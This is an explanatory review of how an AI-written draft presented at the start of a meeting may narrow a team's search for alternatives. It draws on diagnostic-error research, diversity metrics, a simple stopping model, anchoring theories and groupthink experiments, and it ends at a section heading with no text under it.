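# Premature closure in group decisions when an AI draft arrives first

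## What premature closure is and how to measure the range of alternatives

Teams often begin a decision with a draft in hand, and an AI system can now write that draft in the minutes before a meeting. Suppose too many patients at a hospital clinic miss their appointments. The manager asks an AI system what to do and receives a four-page memo recommending text-message reminders, with a budget and a timetable. Six people meet for an hour to discuss it. They debate whether to send one reminder or two, correct the budget, and soften the tone of the messages. These changes improve the memo, but nobody brings up evening appointments or transport for patients who live far away.

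Reminders may be the best thing the clinic could do, and all six people may have known it. Or the memo may have ended a search that had hardly begun. That would be *premature closure*, which happens when a team stops searching for alternatives before it has considered enough of them for the decision at hand.

### A term from medical diagnosis

The term comes from research on how doctors reach a diagnosis. Voytovich, Rippey and Suffredini (1985), in *Premature conclusions in diagnostic reasoning*, asked physicians, residents and students to draw up complete problem lists from three case abstracts. Premature closure was frequent, raters largely agreed on where it occurred, and it seemed about as common among experienced doctors as among beginners. Dubeau, Voytovich and Rippey (1986), in *Premature Conclusions in the Diagnosis of Iron-deficiency Anemia*, audited the records of 35 patients and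 found 24 in which the conclusion seemed premature and unjustified. Other physicians had readily accepted those conclusions without question. This finding is the closest to the clinic's memo, because the people who accepted the conclusion had not reached it themselves. In Graber, Franklin and Gordon's *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005), premature closure was the single most common cause of the errors studied.

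Researchers long inferred closure mostly from the mistakes that followed it. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, tried to observe it directly. They gave 58 medical students twelve written cases, some of which contained a conspicuous but misleading detail. When the detail came at the start, average accuracy fell from 0.27 to 0.11 (1 would mean that every diagnosis was right), and the students read faster, spending 0.44 seconds per word instead of 0.49. When it came at the end, accuracy still fell but reading time did not detectably change. The researchers interpret the faster reading as a sign that the students had already settled on an answer. They acknowledge that students who were only looking for confirmation might also have read faster, and that the instruction to work quickly and trust first impressions may have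 enlarged the effect.

*Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, a randomised trial with simulated patients, is an even closer parallel to a draft that arrives first. Participants who received a diagnosis in advance asked fewer questions about the patient's history, whether the diagnosis was right or wrong, and rarely probed the diagnosis itself. A correct starting point can therefore also shorten a search, possibly without harm.

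Medical researchers can tell when a doctor stopped too soon because their test cases come with a confirmed diagnosis. Researchers who study meetings have no confirmed answer to check against when, for example, a team decides how a clinic should fill its appointments. They can mainly observe the team's *range of alternatives*, meaning how many distinct options it considers and how much those options differ from one another. A narrow range is a reason to suspect premature closure, but whether the closure was in fact premature depends on the decision.

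### Terms that are easy to confuse with it

*Anchoring* is the pull of a first value or proposal on later judgments. UPMC's medical school guide *Selected Biases* (2023) defines anchoring as relying too heavily on early information when interpreting what comes later, and premature closure as failing to consider the alternatives adequately. Either can occur without the other. An anchored team might consider ten options but mark each one down for not resembling the draft, while a team that closed early might have judged its only option soundly.

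*Fixation* means producing new ideas that stay close to the features of an example one has seen. People at the clinic who read the memo and then propose phone reminders, postcard reminders and a reminder app are fixated, even though they are still searching. *Groupthink* is Irving Janis's term for a cohesive group's drive to agree at the expense of weighing alternatives. It depends on relations among the members, so it cannot explain why an analyst working alone with a memo stops looking too soon.

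An *AI draft* is a worked-out proposal, memo or design that an AI system has written. Someone who reads a list of twenty one-line AI suggestions still has to choose among them, whereas in a draft the choice is already made and the remaining work looks like editing. Experimenters often supply lists. In *Timing Matters*, for instance, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave writers ready-made prompts that each asked a language model for four short ideas. Findings about such lists are evidence about drafts only by analogy.

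The same experiment clearly illustrates a difference in order that is central to much of the later research. In the *AI-first order*, people see the AI's output before recording any ideas or judgment of their own, and in the *human-first order*, they record their own first. Half of Qin and colleagues' 60 participants had the model from the start. For the other half, the button that opened it stayed disabled until they had saved at least three ideas.

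In experiments, a *nominal group* is a set of people who generate ideas alone and whose ideas a researcher then pools. Researchers compare these pooled ideas with those from a real meeting.

### What an early draft could change

An early draft could reduce the number of options a team raises, make the options more alike without changing their number, or change only how many survive to the final choice. Studies of AI and ideas often report only one of these outcomes, and guessing the others from it is risky.

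In *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tracked separately how many options teams found and how many they kept. They had 148 three-person teams design a product, with the same language model available to different teams at different times. The *pool* is all the distinct options a team holds when it begins to choose, and the *screen* is the point at which the team compares its options and keeps a few. The researchers estimated the pool from members' written notes at the end of a 15-minute search stage, after removing duplicates, and then counted the proposals in the final submission.

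Teams without AI had about 3.9 ideas in the pool and submitted 2.1 proposals. Teams that had the model during the search stage had 19.8 ideas in the pool but submitted only 2.9 proposals, so a fivefold difference in ideas became a difference of less than one proposal. Teams that got the model only after the search stage went into screening with 3.8 ideas, no more than the teams without AI, but submitted the most proposals, about 3.6. Whether these teams look narrow or broad therefore depends on which count is used. The variety of content within a submission followed neither count. It rose by practically the same amount in both groups with AI, although one had chosen from about twenty ideas and the other from about four.

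The pool also changed in its make-up. Of the 19.8 ideas, 18.6 derived from the model's output, and the teams' own written ideas fell from 3.9 to 1.3. Whether that counts as narrowing depends on what one is worried about. The teams had far more to choose from and had contributed less of it themselves. (Ideas that somebody mentioned without writing down are missing from these figures.)

For the same reason, the likeness of a team's options to the AI's text should be measured separately from their range. Qin and colleagues counted each writer's distinct ideas and separately computed how much their wording overlapped with that of the model's ideas, giving more weight to rarer words. A team that copied twelve quite different options word for word from an AI system would score high on both likeness and range, so high likeness shows where the options came from but not how many there were.

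*Within-team diversity* is how much one team's options differ from each other, and *across-team diversity* is how much options differ between teams. Suppose ten clinics each ask an AI system for advice and all end up discussing the same five sensible options. Each meeting covers a respectable range, but the ten clinics together have considered only five options. Premature closure in a meeting concerns within-team diversity. Across-team diversity matters to anyone who depends on the clinics trying different things, such as a health ministry that hopes to learn from them.

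Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, made the corresponding split for individual people and AI sessions. They asked 99 people and 99 separate sessions of GPT-4o for ten fitness product ideas each, and sorted every idea by field, psychological need and product form. They used only first ideas to measure how much people differed from one another, and did the same for sessions. Ten people's first ideas covered 14.3 categories on average, while ten sessions' first ideas covered 8.7. With a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure was 4.2, close to the minimum of 3 set by placing every idea in three categories. Ten teams that each ask for one recommendation may therefore get much the same recommendation. Deng and colleagues measured the range of a single person or session by how quickly new categories appeared over its ten ideas.

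Studies that pool everybody's ideas before measuring their variety mix diversity within teams with diversity between teams. A lower figure could mean that each team narrowed its search, or that each team searched as widely as before but in the same places as the others. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) addresses this problem in its appendix by reporting the diversity among ideas that a model produced from one set of papers, averaged over ten sets, alongside the diversity of all the ideas together. The same simple calculation would work for meetings, with teams in place of sets of papers.

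### Counting options and measuring how far apart they are

The simplest measure is the number of distinct options. It is easy to understand, but someone has to decide which options are distinct. If the clinic lists a reminder two days ahead and a reminder one day ahead, a strict judge counts one option and a lenient judge counts two.

A popular way to avoid that decision is to let a computer measure the distance between texts. An *embedding* is a long list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. One can think of the list as an arrow in a space with several hundred dimensions. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, and one minus the cosine serves as the distance between the two texts. The average of this distance over all pairs of ideas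 is the mean pairwise distance:

D = [2 / (N(N − 1))] × Σ (1 − zᵢ · zⱼ)

Here N is the number of ideas, and each z is an idea's arrow scaled to length 1, so the product zᵢ · zⱼ is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. The sum includes each pair once, so twelve ideas give 66 pairs.

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) illustrates distance between ideas with three products for students. An adjustable book holder and an adjustable laptop riser are close together, while a strap that fastens a water bottle to a backpack is far from both. In the paper's data, product ideas from business students had an average similarity of 0.22 and those from GPT-4 had 0.41, so the mean distances (1 minus similarity) were 0.78 and 0.59.

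Deng and colleagues question these similarity scores because embeddings pick up wording as well as meaning. Two people's suggestions to eat more fruit had a similarity of only 0.37, whereas a "smart" kettlebell and a "smart" jump rope, both suggested by a language model, had 0.71. One could reply that the last two ideas really are similar, since both are gym equipment with sensors and an app. In Deng and colleagues' comparison, the gap between people and the model was two to three times as large when measured with embeddings as with categories, but in the same direction. Terwiesch and colleagues checked for the same problem by having a language model rephrase all the ideas, and 80 to 90% of their gap remained. Wording therefore seems to enlarge the measured gap but not to account for all of it.

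Embeddings are less reliable for judging whether two particular options are really different. In *StructSim*, Yang, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked engineers which of two variants was closer to an original design idea. Embeddings of the whole text agreed with the engineers' majority 52% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 87% for a method that breaks each idea into its purpose, mechanism and implementation. Many of the comparisons were designed to be hard, but embeddings were right 94% of the time when the variants differed only in whether they kept the original's core mechanism. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), people judged the diversity of whole sets of proposals, and an embedding-based score agreed with the majority in 87% of cases. Embeddings seem adequate for comparing large sets of options, but poor for deciding whether the fourth option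 in a memo is a real alternative to the third.

The other common approach is to sort the options into categories and measure how evenly they are spread. If p is the share of options in a category, then Σp², the sum of the squared shares, is the probability that two options drawn at random from the list, with replacement, fall in the same category. Its reciprocal, 1/Σp², is the *effective number of categories*, which ecologists use for species and political scientists use for parties. The effective number is 4 when the options are spread evenly over four categories and 1 when they all fall into one.

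Suppose the clinic's team had come up with twelve ideas: ten for reminders, one for changing the opening hours and one for a transport scheme. The shares are 10/12, 1/12 and 1/12, their squares add up to 102/144, or 0.71, and the effective number is 1.4. A second team has six ideas, two of each kind. Its squared shares add up to 1/3, and its effective number is 3.

| | First team | Second team |
|---|---|---|
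| Ideas | 12 | 6 |
| Reminders, opening hours, transport | 10, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Categories with at least one idea | 3 | 3 |
| Effective number of categories | 1.4 | 3 |
| Pairs of ideas from different categories | 21 of 66 (32%) | 12 of 15 (80%) |

The longer list covers a narrower range of ideas. The last row shows the crudest form of mean pairwise distance, which counts two ideas as 0 apart if they are of the same kind and 1 apart if they are not. It ranks the teams the same way.

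Still, the first team did mention transport. If its members considered that idea properly, the nine extra reminders may have done little more than take up time, and the effective number of 1.4 makes their search look worse than it was. It makes sense to report both the plain number of categories and the effective number.

The result also depends on who defines the categories and which formula they use. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) studied 73 website designs that people made with AI. The effective number of distinct designs was 6.0 by the formula above, 8.0 by a related formula that gives rare categories more weight, and 12.0 by the Vendi score, which uses the similarity of every pair of designs and needs no categories. An effective number is therefore useful mainly for comparison with others computed the same way.

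### Why fewer alternatives can be enough

These measures don't show how good a decision is. Terwiesch and colleagues asked potential customers how likely they were to buy each of 400 products, half of them students' ideas and half GPT-4's. The AI ideas were much more alike, but they made up 35 of the 40 best-rated products. The students' ideas least like GPT-4's tended to attract less interest. The researchers treat diversity as a means to finding a better best idea. Higher average quality can make up for a good deal of similarity, at least for cheap consumer products judged by what people say they would buy.

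Extra options also do not always help. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, teams that got the model only after the search stage submitted 73% more proposals than teams without AI, but expert raters' creativity scores showed no detectable gain. Teams whose extra ideas arrived before the screening stage did get higher ratings. Each additional option takes time to compare, which leaves a team less time to develop the one it will choose.

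A short list is weak evidence that a team closed its search too early. Stronger evidence would be an option that the team left out and would have preferred if it had considered it. For the clinic, getting that evidence would require finding out how evening appointments would have affected attendance and what they would have cost.

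## Theory: why an early draft could narrow the search, and when stopping is reasonable

A team that takes the first option it sees may have chosen well. We can work out when this is so by first considering an idealised team that judges every option correctly and weighs the benefit of looking at one more against the time and effort required. The psychological theories then describe different ways a real team could depart from this ideal after reading a draft.

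### When good enough is enough

In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon argued that people usually accept an option that is good enough, because finding the best one would take more time and thought than they have. He called this *satisficing*. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a study of people who made predictions with help from an AI system, uses this idea to explain why people stay close to the AI's answer.

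Simon's idea leaves open how good "good enough" should be. A standard model of search gives an answer. Suppose the options for filling the clinic's appointments have values spread evenly between 0 and 100, and that working out a new option costs the team 2 points' worth of staff time. The team can always return to the best option it has found so far, whose value is x. A new option beats x with probability (100 − x)/100, and when it does, it beats it by (100 − x)/2 on average. The expected gain from one more option is therefore

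(100 − x)/100 × (100 − x)/2 = (100 − x)² / 200

At x = 50 the gain is 12.5, well above the cost of 2. At x = 80 the gain is exactly 2, so the team should keep looking until it has an option worth more than 80, and then stop. One option in five is that good, so the team will look at five on average. The option it accepts will be worth 90 on average, which leaves 80 after subtracting 10 for the search.

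Now an AI draft arrives, free of charge, before the team has considered anything. If the draft is worth 85, one more option would bring an expected gain of only 1.1 at a cost of 2, and the team is right to stop at once. If the draft looks like 85 but is worth 60, the team stops just as quickly and ends up with 60, when searching would have given it 80 on average. Someone who sat in on the meeting and counted options would see no difference between the two cases. (A draft that is worth 60 and looks it does no harm, because the team carries on as if the draft had never arrived.)

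Teams seldom know which kind of draft they have. Suppose a share p of the drafts that look like 85 really are worth 85, and the rest are worth 60. Their average worth is 60 + 25p, which reaches 80 when p is 0.8. A team that cannot examine the draft further should therefore accept it only if at least four in five such drafts are really worth 85. If the team can first find out the draft's true value, the expected result at p = 0.8 rises from 80 to 84. Checking is then worth up to 4 points, the same amount deducted for two new options. The team gains less from checking when it is already fairly sure that the draft is good or that it is bad.

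The model is crude because real options don't come from a known range, and their values may remain uncertain until long after the decision. It also assumes that the team judges each option as it arrives. If a team instead collects a pool of options and then screens them, what matters is whether new options arrive before or after the screening. The assumption that a longer search turns up more good options has some support. *From Quantity to Quality* (Rietzschel, 2005) cites two brainstorming studies in which the number of ideas and the number of good ideas correlated at 0.82 and 0.69, though some correlation is expected because the total includes the good ideas.

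*The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices* (Gurney, Miller and Pynadath, 2023) reports an experiment in which people tried fewer options when an AI system helped them search. The 397 participants turned two dials to find the setting with the highest score. They saw the score of each setting they tried and decided for themselves when to stop. They did two tasks alone and then two with an AI helper that controlled one of the dials. They submitted 43.2 settings over the two tasks alone but only 30.4 over the two with the helper, and their scores, adjusted for difficulty, fell slightly, from 3.72 to 3.61.

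The number of tries in unexplored regions stayed at about 13.5, so participants had mostly cut back on fine-tuning near settings they already knew. People shown their scores as points gained submitted 6 fewer settings and did about as well as before, while people shown them as points lost submitted 20 fewer and did worse. Everyone worked alone first, so practice or fatigue may explain some of the decline, although the largest drop came when the helper appeared. The helper also compared two settings for every one submitted, so the total search shrank less than the participants' own search.

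### Why a draft might look better than it is

A team in the model loses 20 points by mistaking a draft worth 60 for one worth 85. One theory of anchoring, *selective accessibility*, could explain this mistake. Strack and Mussweiler, in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (1997), describe someone who is asked whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles. If she doesn't know, she considers whether it is about that long, perhaps by picturing the distance from the north of the United States to the south. That picture is still fresh in her mind when she estimates the actual length, so her estimate comes out high. If the question had mentioned 200 miles, she might have pictured only Louisiana and given a lower estimate.

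Something similar could happen with the clinic's memo. People who ask themselves whether text reminders would work may remember patients who forgot their appointments more readily than patients who couldn't leave work, and so judge the proposal on mostly favourable evidence. This is an extrapolation, since the theory is about numerical estimates.

In their first study, Strack and Mussweiler asked 32 students about the dimensions of well-known buildings. Some said, for example, whether the Brandenburg Gate was taller or shorter than 150 metres, and others compared its height with 25 metres. Then they estimated either its height or its width. If only the number mattered, 150 should have raised both kinds of estimate. The gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor groups was 1.75 standard deviations when both questions concerned the same dimension, but only 0.24 when the dimension changed. The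 students seem to have carried over what they had thought about the building's height, and not just a number, although each condition had only eight people.

Later tests have mostly failed to support the theory. In *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019) tried to replicate an experiment that had supported it, and found no evidence of selective accessibility in five experiments. *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value* had people name an example after comparing something with an anchor, to test whether the anchor had brought matching examples to mind. As the title indicates, it had not. Some work still defends the theory, including *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist*.

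The main rival explanation is *insufficient adjustment*. On this account people start from the anchor, move away from it step by step, and stop at the first value that seems plausible, which is satisficing on a small scale. More time should then mean less anchoring. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, ran four preregistered studies with 898 people in total and found no such effect of time. In one of them, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers. Those with a time limit took about half as long as the others but were not significantly more anchored. (They also didn't report feeling more hurried, so the test may have been gentler than the researchers intended.)

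Anchoring is better established than any explanation of it. In the river study, high anchors raised the average estimate by 1,567 kilometres compared with low ones. But an anchor seems to affect people only if they consider it. The entry on *Incidental environmental anchors* in the FLoRA Replication Atlas, a database of repeated experiments, lists two failed attempts to show that numbers merely present in the surroundings affect estimates. One found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.30 in the original study. On that evidence, an unread memo should have little effect, but one that the team has to compare with its own views could have a large effect.

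Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts who listed arguments against an anchor were less influenced by it. They predicted this from selective accessibility, but we would expect it just as much if people simply give too much credit to a figure they haven't questioned.

### What comes to mind after reading

A team might judge the draft well and still fail to think of anything better. Bernard Nijstad and Wolfgang Stroebe's model, *search for ideas in associative memory*, describes how that could happen. According to *How the group affects the mind* (2006), people search their memory repeatedly for ideas, and each search has two stages. They first activate knowledge relevant to the problem and then produce ideas from it. Other people's ideas help with the first stage by acting as cues. How long people persist depends partly on how often they try to think of an idea and fail.

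Chan, Siangliulue and colleagues (2017), in *Semantically Far Inspirations Considered Harmful?*, describe how this search moves from one idea to the next. While an area of memory is still productive, successive ideas tend to resemble each other. When it stops yielding ideas, the person reaches an impasse and has to find another area, which is slow and takes effort. On this theory, the clinic's memo would cause fixation by starting the team's search in the area of forgetfulness, where they will find phone calls and postcards but probably not transport.

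A cue can also help, since a draft that proposed transport would open up an area the six people might never have reached by themselves. Timing seems to matter too. Chan and colleagues had 245 people think of themes and props for weddings and showed some of them other people's suggestions. Compared with people who saw no suggestions, those who always received ones far from their own last idea worked more slowly, explored each theme less, and did not produce significantly more novel ideas. Distant suggestions were a problem when they arrived while someone was still productively following a line of thought. A draft at the start of a meeting doesn't interrupt anyone's thinking, so the experiment is more informative about AI suggestions that come halfway through.

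Fixation can lead a team to stop early even when it correctly judges every option in front of it. Suppose the draft is worth 75 and the team values it correctly, but can now think only of variants worth between 70 and 80. One more variant would bring an expected gain of 1.25, less than its cost of 2, so the team stops. An option from the full range would have brought an expected gain of 3.1. The team followed the stopping rule correctly but stopped too soon, because it judged all the remaining options by the ones it thought of.

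The members may not notice that they have run out of ideas. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, Nijstad, Stroebe and a colleague suggested that people overrate brainstorming in groups because they can feel productive while the group keeps making progress, even when they contribute nothing themselves. Editing a draft would presumably give a similar feeling of progress.

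A shared source may also lead different people to the same ideas. PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes an experiment in which people separately came up with unusual uses for everyday objects, and the researchers then combined their ideas into groups. Using Google could help an individual find more uses, but the groups without internet access had more diverse ideas.

### The wish to be finished

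A team may stop searching because the draft looks good or nothing else comes to mind, but also because its members want the matter settled. Kruglanski and Webster (1996), in *Motivated closing of the mind*, call the desire for a definite answer the *need for closure*. Some people have more of it than others, and circumstances can raise it in anyone. It involves *urgency*, or "seizing", which is the inclination to reach an answer as soon as possible, and *permanence*, or "freezing", which is the inclination to keep that answer for as long as possible. The paper lists group decisions among the many things the need for closure affects.

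In the stopping model, urgency acts like an added cost. If each new option feels as though it costs 8 points, the team will accept anything above 60, since (100 − 60)²/200 is 8. Suppose the real cost is still 2. Without a draft, an impatient team would look at 2.5 options on average instead of 5 and end up with 75 after costs instead of 80, a small loss. If the same team starts with a correctly labelled draft worth 61, it will stop at once with 61. The loss is larger because the draft only just passes the lowered standard, whereas the options the team would have found and accepted without it are worth 80 on average.

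If delay does that much harm, perhaps because patients are going untreated in the meantime, 60 is the right standard and the team is not being impatient.

The model has no counterpart to permanence. An ideal searcher who learned on Tuesday that Monday's draft was worth only 60 would resume the search, while a team that had frozen would explain the new information away. An AI draft seems well suited to both tendencies because it provides a definite answer when the team has none, but this is conjecture.

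### When everyone has read the same draft

The stopping model treats the team as one person. To see what changes with several people, suppose five members of the clinic's team each estimate, on the scale from 0 to 100, how much the reminder plan would achieve. All of them have read the memo, which contains an estimate too, and each reports

(1 − w) × own estimate + w × draft's estimate

where w is the weight of the draft. Assume that the members' own estimates are right on average, with independent errors whose standard deviation is 20, and that w is 0.4. The standard deviation of their reports is then 0.6 × 20 = 12. It falls from 20 to 12 whether the draft is exactly right or hopelessly wrong, so the greater agreement in the room is no evidence that the draft is right.

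Whether the group becomes more accurate depends on how far off the draft is. The average of five independent estimates has a typical error of 20/√5, or 8.9, and a mean squared error of 80. If the draft is off by b, the mean squared error becomes

0.6² × 80 + 0.4² × b² = 28.8 + 0.16b²

which is more than 80 when b is more than about 18. The same calculation for a single member starts from 400 instead of 80, and the draft makes that member less accurate only when b is more than 40.

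| Draft is off by | Spread of reports | Typical error of one member | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no draft) | 20 | 20 | 8.9 |
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 12 | 12.6 | 6.7 |
| 30 | 12 | 17.0 | 13.1 |
| 50 | 12 | 23.3 | 20.7 |

When the draft is off by 30, each member's estimate is more accurate on average than it would be without the draft, but the group's average is less accurate. Averaging cancels much of the members' own error because some guess too high and others too low, but it doesn't cancel the draft's error, which is in all five reports.

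The limit of 18 holds only if colleagues' errors are independent. Colleagues who trained together and see the same patients will share some of their mistakes. If half the variance in their errors is shared, their average without a draft has a typical error of 15.5. The draft then makes the average worse only if it is off by more than 31, so it is less likely to harm the estimate of a like-minded team.

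### Is following good advice a bias?

All of this could give the impression that being influenced by a draft is a weakness. Rastogi and colleagues do treat it as one. They describe a person's judgment between two answers with a modified form of Bayes' rule:

final odds = (evidence)^α × (AI's prediction)^β × (prior odds)^γ

Each term is a ratio that shows how strongly something favours one answer over the other. When all three exponents are 1, the person combines the information correctly. Anchoring bias means β is greater than 1, so the AI's prediction counts for more than it should.

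In their first experiment, 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass a course while seeing an AI's prediction. The researchers told them the AI was right 85% of the time and chose 15 practice cases in which it was right about that often. In the 36 test cases it was right only 58% of the time, partly because the researchers had reversed eight correct predictions. Workers disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds per case, and 67% of the time when they had 25 seconds.

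A second experiment, with 479 people, gave participants three useful facts about each student that the AI lacked. When the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, people working alone were right 62% of the time, while those who saw its prediction were right 36 to 44% of the time. Rastogi and colleagues take this as evidence of harm from anchoring bias. Across all cases, however, people were right about 62% of the time alone and 61 to 62% with the AI.

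Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, objects that this is not a bias. Anyone who gives advice some weight will do better when it is right and worse when it is wrong, and can avoid being misled only by ignoring the advice entirely. In the classic demonstration of anchoring, a rigged wheel of fortune stopped at 10 or 65, and people who had seen the higher number gave higher estimates of the share of African countries in the United Nations. The number appeared random, so it should not have influenced them. The workers, by contrast, had reason to follow the AI's advice, because the researchers had told them it was 85% accurate and their practice cases confirmed it.

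Rastogi and colleagues' own formula supports the objection. Someone who believes the AI is right 85% of the time should multiply the odds by 85/15, or 5.7, with β equal to 1. Someone who knows it is right 60% of the time and has a β of 4.3 multiplies them by the same amount. The two agree with the AI equally often, and the experiments measured agreement. The finding about time doesn't settle the matter either. Collins points out that it barely reaches statistical significance, and Röseler and colleagues found no effect of time in their studies of anchoring.

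Collins goes further and suggests that people usually rely on algorithms too little. He cites a review of 106 experiments, which found that people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone, except on creative tasks. This gives his claim limited support, because the shortfall could come from relying on the AI too little where it is better or too much where the person is better.

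In the clinic example, Collins is plainly right if the draft is worth 85, because a team that stops at once has simply used good advice. If the draft looks like 85 but is worth 60, the outcome is bad, but the reasoning may have been sound, depending on whether the team had grounds to think that at least four in five such drafts are as good as they look. A team that has followed up its earlier drafts might have such grounds, and would then just have been unlucky, but one that has never checked a draft can only go by how convincing the memo sounds. The workers in the experiment had been misled about the AI's accuracy, whereas most teams have no figure for it.

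The tasks also differ. Rastogi and colleagues describe an anchor as limiting the exploration of alternative hypotheses, but their participants chose only between "pass" and "fail", and both options were always in view. The experiments measured agreement and accuracy and could not show whether anyone stopped looking for alternatives. In the clinic, the idea of evening appointments can drop out simply because nobody mentions it, without anyone rejecting it.

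The objection is harder to sustain when all the members see the same draft. Suppose such drafts are right on average, with a typical error of 24.5. The best weight for a member deciding alone is then 400/(400 + 600), the 0.4 assumed above, so nobody is biased. Yet the typical error of the group's average rises from 8.9 to 11.2, because all five members' estimates include the same draft. The best weight for the group as a whole would be 0.12. Collins's argument therefore shows that no individual member is biased, but not that the group used the draft well. Members could allow for this if they knew that the others had read the draft too, or the team could average its own estimates first and then include the draft once.

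### A model in which anchoring helps

A recent mathematical model seems to point the other way. In Tu and Goel (2026), in *Anchored Sequential Deliberation*, a group settles on a position between 0 and 1, for instance how strict a rule should be. In each round two randomly chosen members revise the current position. Both first move their demands towards it, by a share λ of the distance, and then bargain. The new position is

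(1 − λ) × median of (first member's ideal, second member's ideal, current position) + λ × current position

Tu and Goel measure the result by its average distance from what the members want, and compare that with the minimum achievable distance. In the long run, stronger anchoring never increases the average distance and often reduces it. If the members' ideals are spread evenly, the distance without anchoring is 14% above the minimum. It is 5 to 7% above when λ is 0.4, and less than 2% above when λ is 0.8. In the least favourable case, it stays 21% above the minimum regardless of anchoring.

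This is anchoring in a different sense, because the members are drawn to the current position, which changes every round and increasingly reflects what earlier pairs wanted. Staying close to it keeps any single pair from pulling the group to an extreme. An AI draft doesn't reflect anyone's wishes until people start to edit it. If λ were 0.4 and every pair were drawn to the original draft instead, the group would end up 40% of the way from its unanchored position to the draft, however many rounds it went on. Another difference is that Tu and Goel measure how well preferences are satisfied, whereas the five estimates above could be checked against a true value.

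Their model resembles a meeting that edits a document, and their example is a laboratory whose students revise a professor's draft rules. But the benefits come only after the starting draft has lost most of its influence, and stronger anchoring delays that. If six people each took one turn in a pair, they would complete only three rounds. When λ is 0.8, at least half of the difference between two possible starting drafts remains after three rounds.

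## Experiments without AI on early proposals, anchors and option generation

Psychologists studied meetings that opened with a proposal decades before AI systems could write one. Some proposals came from the group's leader or an outside expert, and others were only a number on a questionnaire. These experiments give fairly good evidence that an early proposal can reduce the number of options a group discusses. The reasons are less clear, and they matter because an AI draft shares only some of the properties of a leader's proposal.

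### Leaders who state a preference early

Irving Janis derived his theory of groupthink from decisions by American governments. Four had ended badly: the failure to prepare Pearl Harbor for an attack, the advance into North Korea, the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and the escalation of the war in Vietnam. He compared them with two that had gone well, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. He later added the Watergate cover-up as a fifth failure.

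*Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) lays out Janis's groupthink model as a chain of causes. In this model, a cohesive group is at risk when it is isolated from outsiders, its leader pushes a particular view, it lacks methodical procedures, or its members have similar backgrounds. Stress adds to the risk. The members then strive for agreement, keep their doubts to themselves and come to believe that everyone agrees. This leads to seven defects in decision-making, including an incomplete survey of alternatives, which is close to premature closure, and a failure to reconsider rejected options.

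*Alive and Well after 25 Years*, a review of groupthink research (Esser, 1998), reports that McCauley reanalysed the missile crisis in 1989 and found two separate decisions. President Kennedy and his advisers quickly agreed on a tough military response. They then considered carefully what form it should take, and settled on a naval blockade. McCauley classed the first decision as groupthink and the second as sound. Counting only the military options they compared would miss the early narrowing. The clinic's team could likewise settle early on sending reminders, then carefully compare six kinds.

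Case studies like these are weak evidence, because the researchers knew how each decision had turned out. Aldag and Fuller point out that people who hear of a bad outcome tend to infer a bad process. They also criticise Esser and Lindoerfer's study of the official report on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Esser and Lindoerfer coded 88 statements from the report, and twice as many indicated groupthink as counted against it. The ratio rose during the 24 hours before the launch, which they took as a sign of groupthink. But agreement rises in any group that is about to decide, including one that has considered everything it should.

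Experiments avoid the problem of hindsight. In 1977 Flowers had teams of undergraduates discuss a crisis over a school's staff. Flowers trained some leaders to press for their own decision and for unanimity, and others to be open. In some teams the members knew each other, and in others they were strangers. Teams with open leaders suggested more solutions and used more of the available facts, but whether the members knew each other made no difference.

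Leana ran a similar experiment in 1985 with a hypothetical business problem. Teams with directive leaders proposed and discussed fewer solutions than teams whose leaders encouraged participation. When a directive leader stated a preferred solution early, the team tended to accept it. In private, however, the members of these teams agreed with their leader's solution less, so they had apparently given in without being persuaded.

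Most of the later evidence on leaders is consistent with this. Fodor and Smith found that groups considered fewer proposals when their leader had a strong need for power. In *Testing the groupthink model*, groups whose leaders promoted their own solution discussed fewer facts and decided faster. Moorhead and Montanari found an exception among business students in a management game. Teams whose leaders promoted a solution were more likely to discourage dissent, but they considered more alternatives. That study relied on questionnaires, which may explain part of the difference from experiments that counted what people proposed.

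Not much else in Janis's model has held up. Aldag and Fuller knew of no study that had tested the whole model, and of none whose results fully agreed with it. Experiments show little consistent effect of cohesion, which Janis thought essential. In Leana's experiment, members of cohesive groups censored themselves less than members of other groups did. Esser cites a meta-analysis of nine experiments that found no overall relation between cohesion and the quality of decisions. Of the causes Janis proposed, a leader who takes sides has the most support, and poor procedures have some.

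Aldag and Fuller are suspicious even of that result, because a leader who promotes one view and discourages discussion of the others has, almost by definition, caused an incomplete survey of alternatives. The objection is fair, and it matters for AI drafts. Both experiments combined an early proposal with a leader who pushed for it, and an AI draft supplies only the early proposal. To separate the two, an experiment would need leaders who state a preference and then chair an open discussion, and neither Flowers nor Leana seems to have included any.

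All the participants were also students working on problems that had no consequences for them, which is one reason Paul Nutt's records of real organisational decisions are valuable. The main finding concerns the number of solutions. A directive leader who happens to be right may save the group time, as a good draft does in the stopping model.

### Why the first popular solution tends to win

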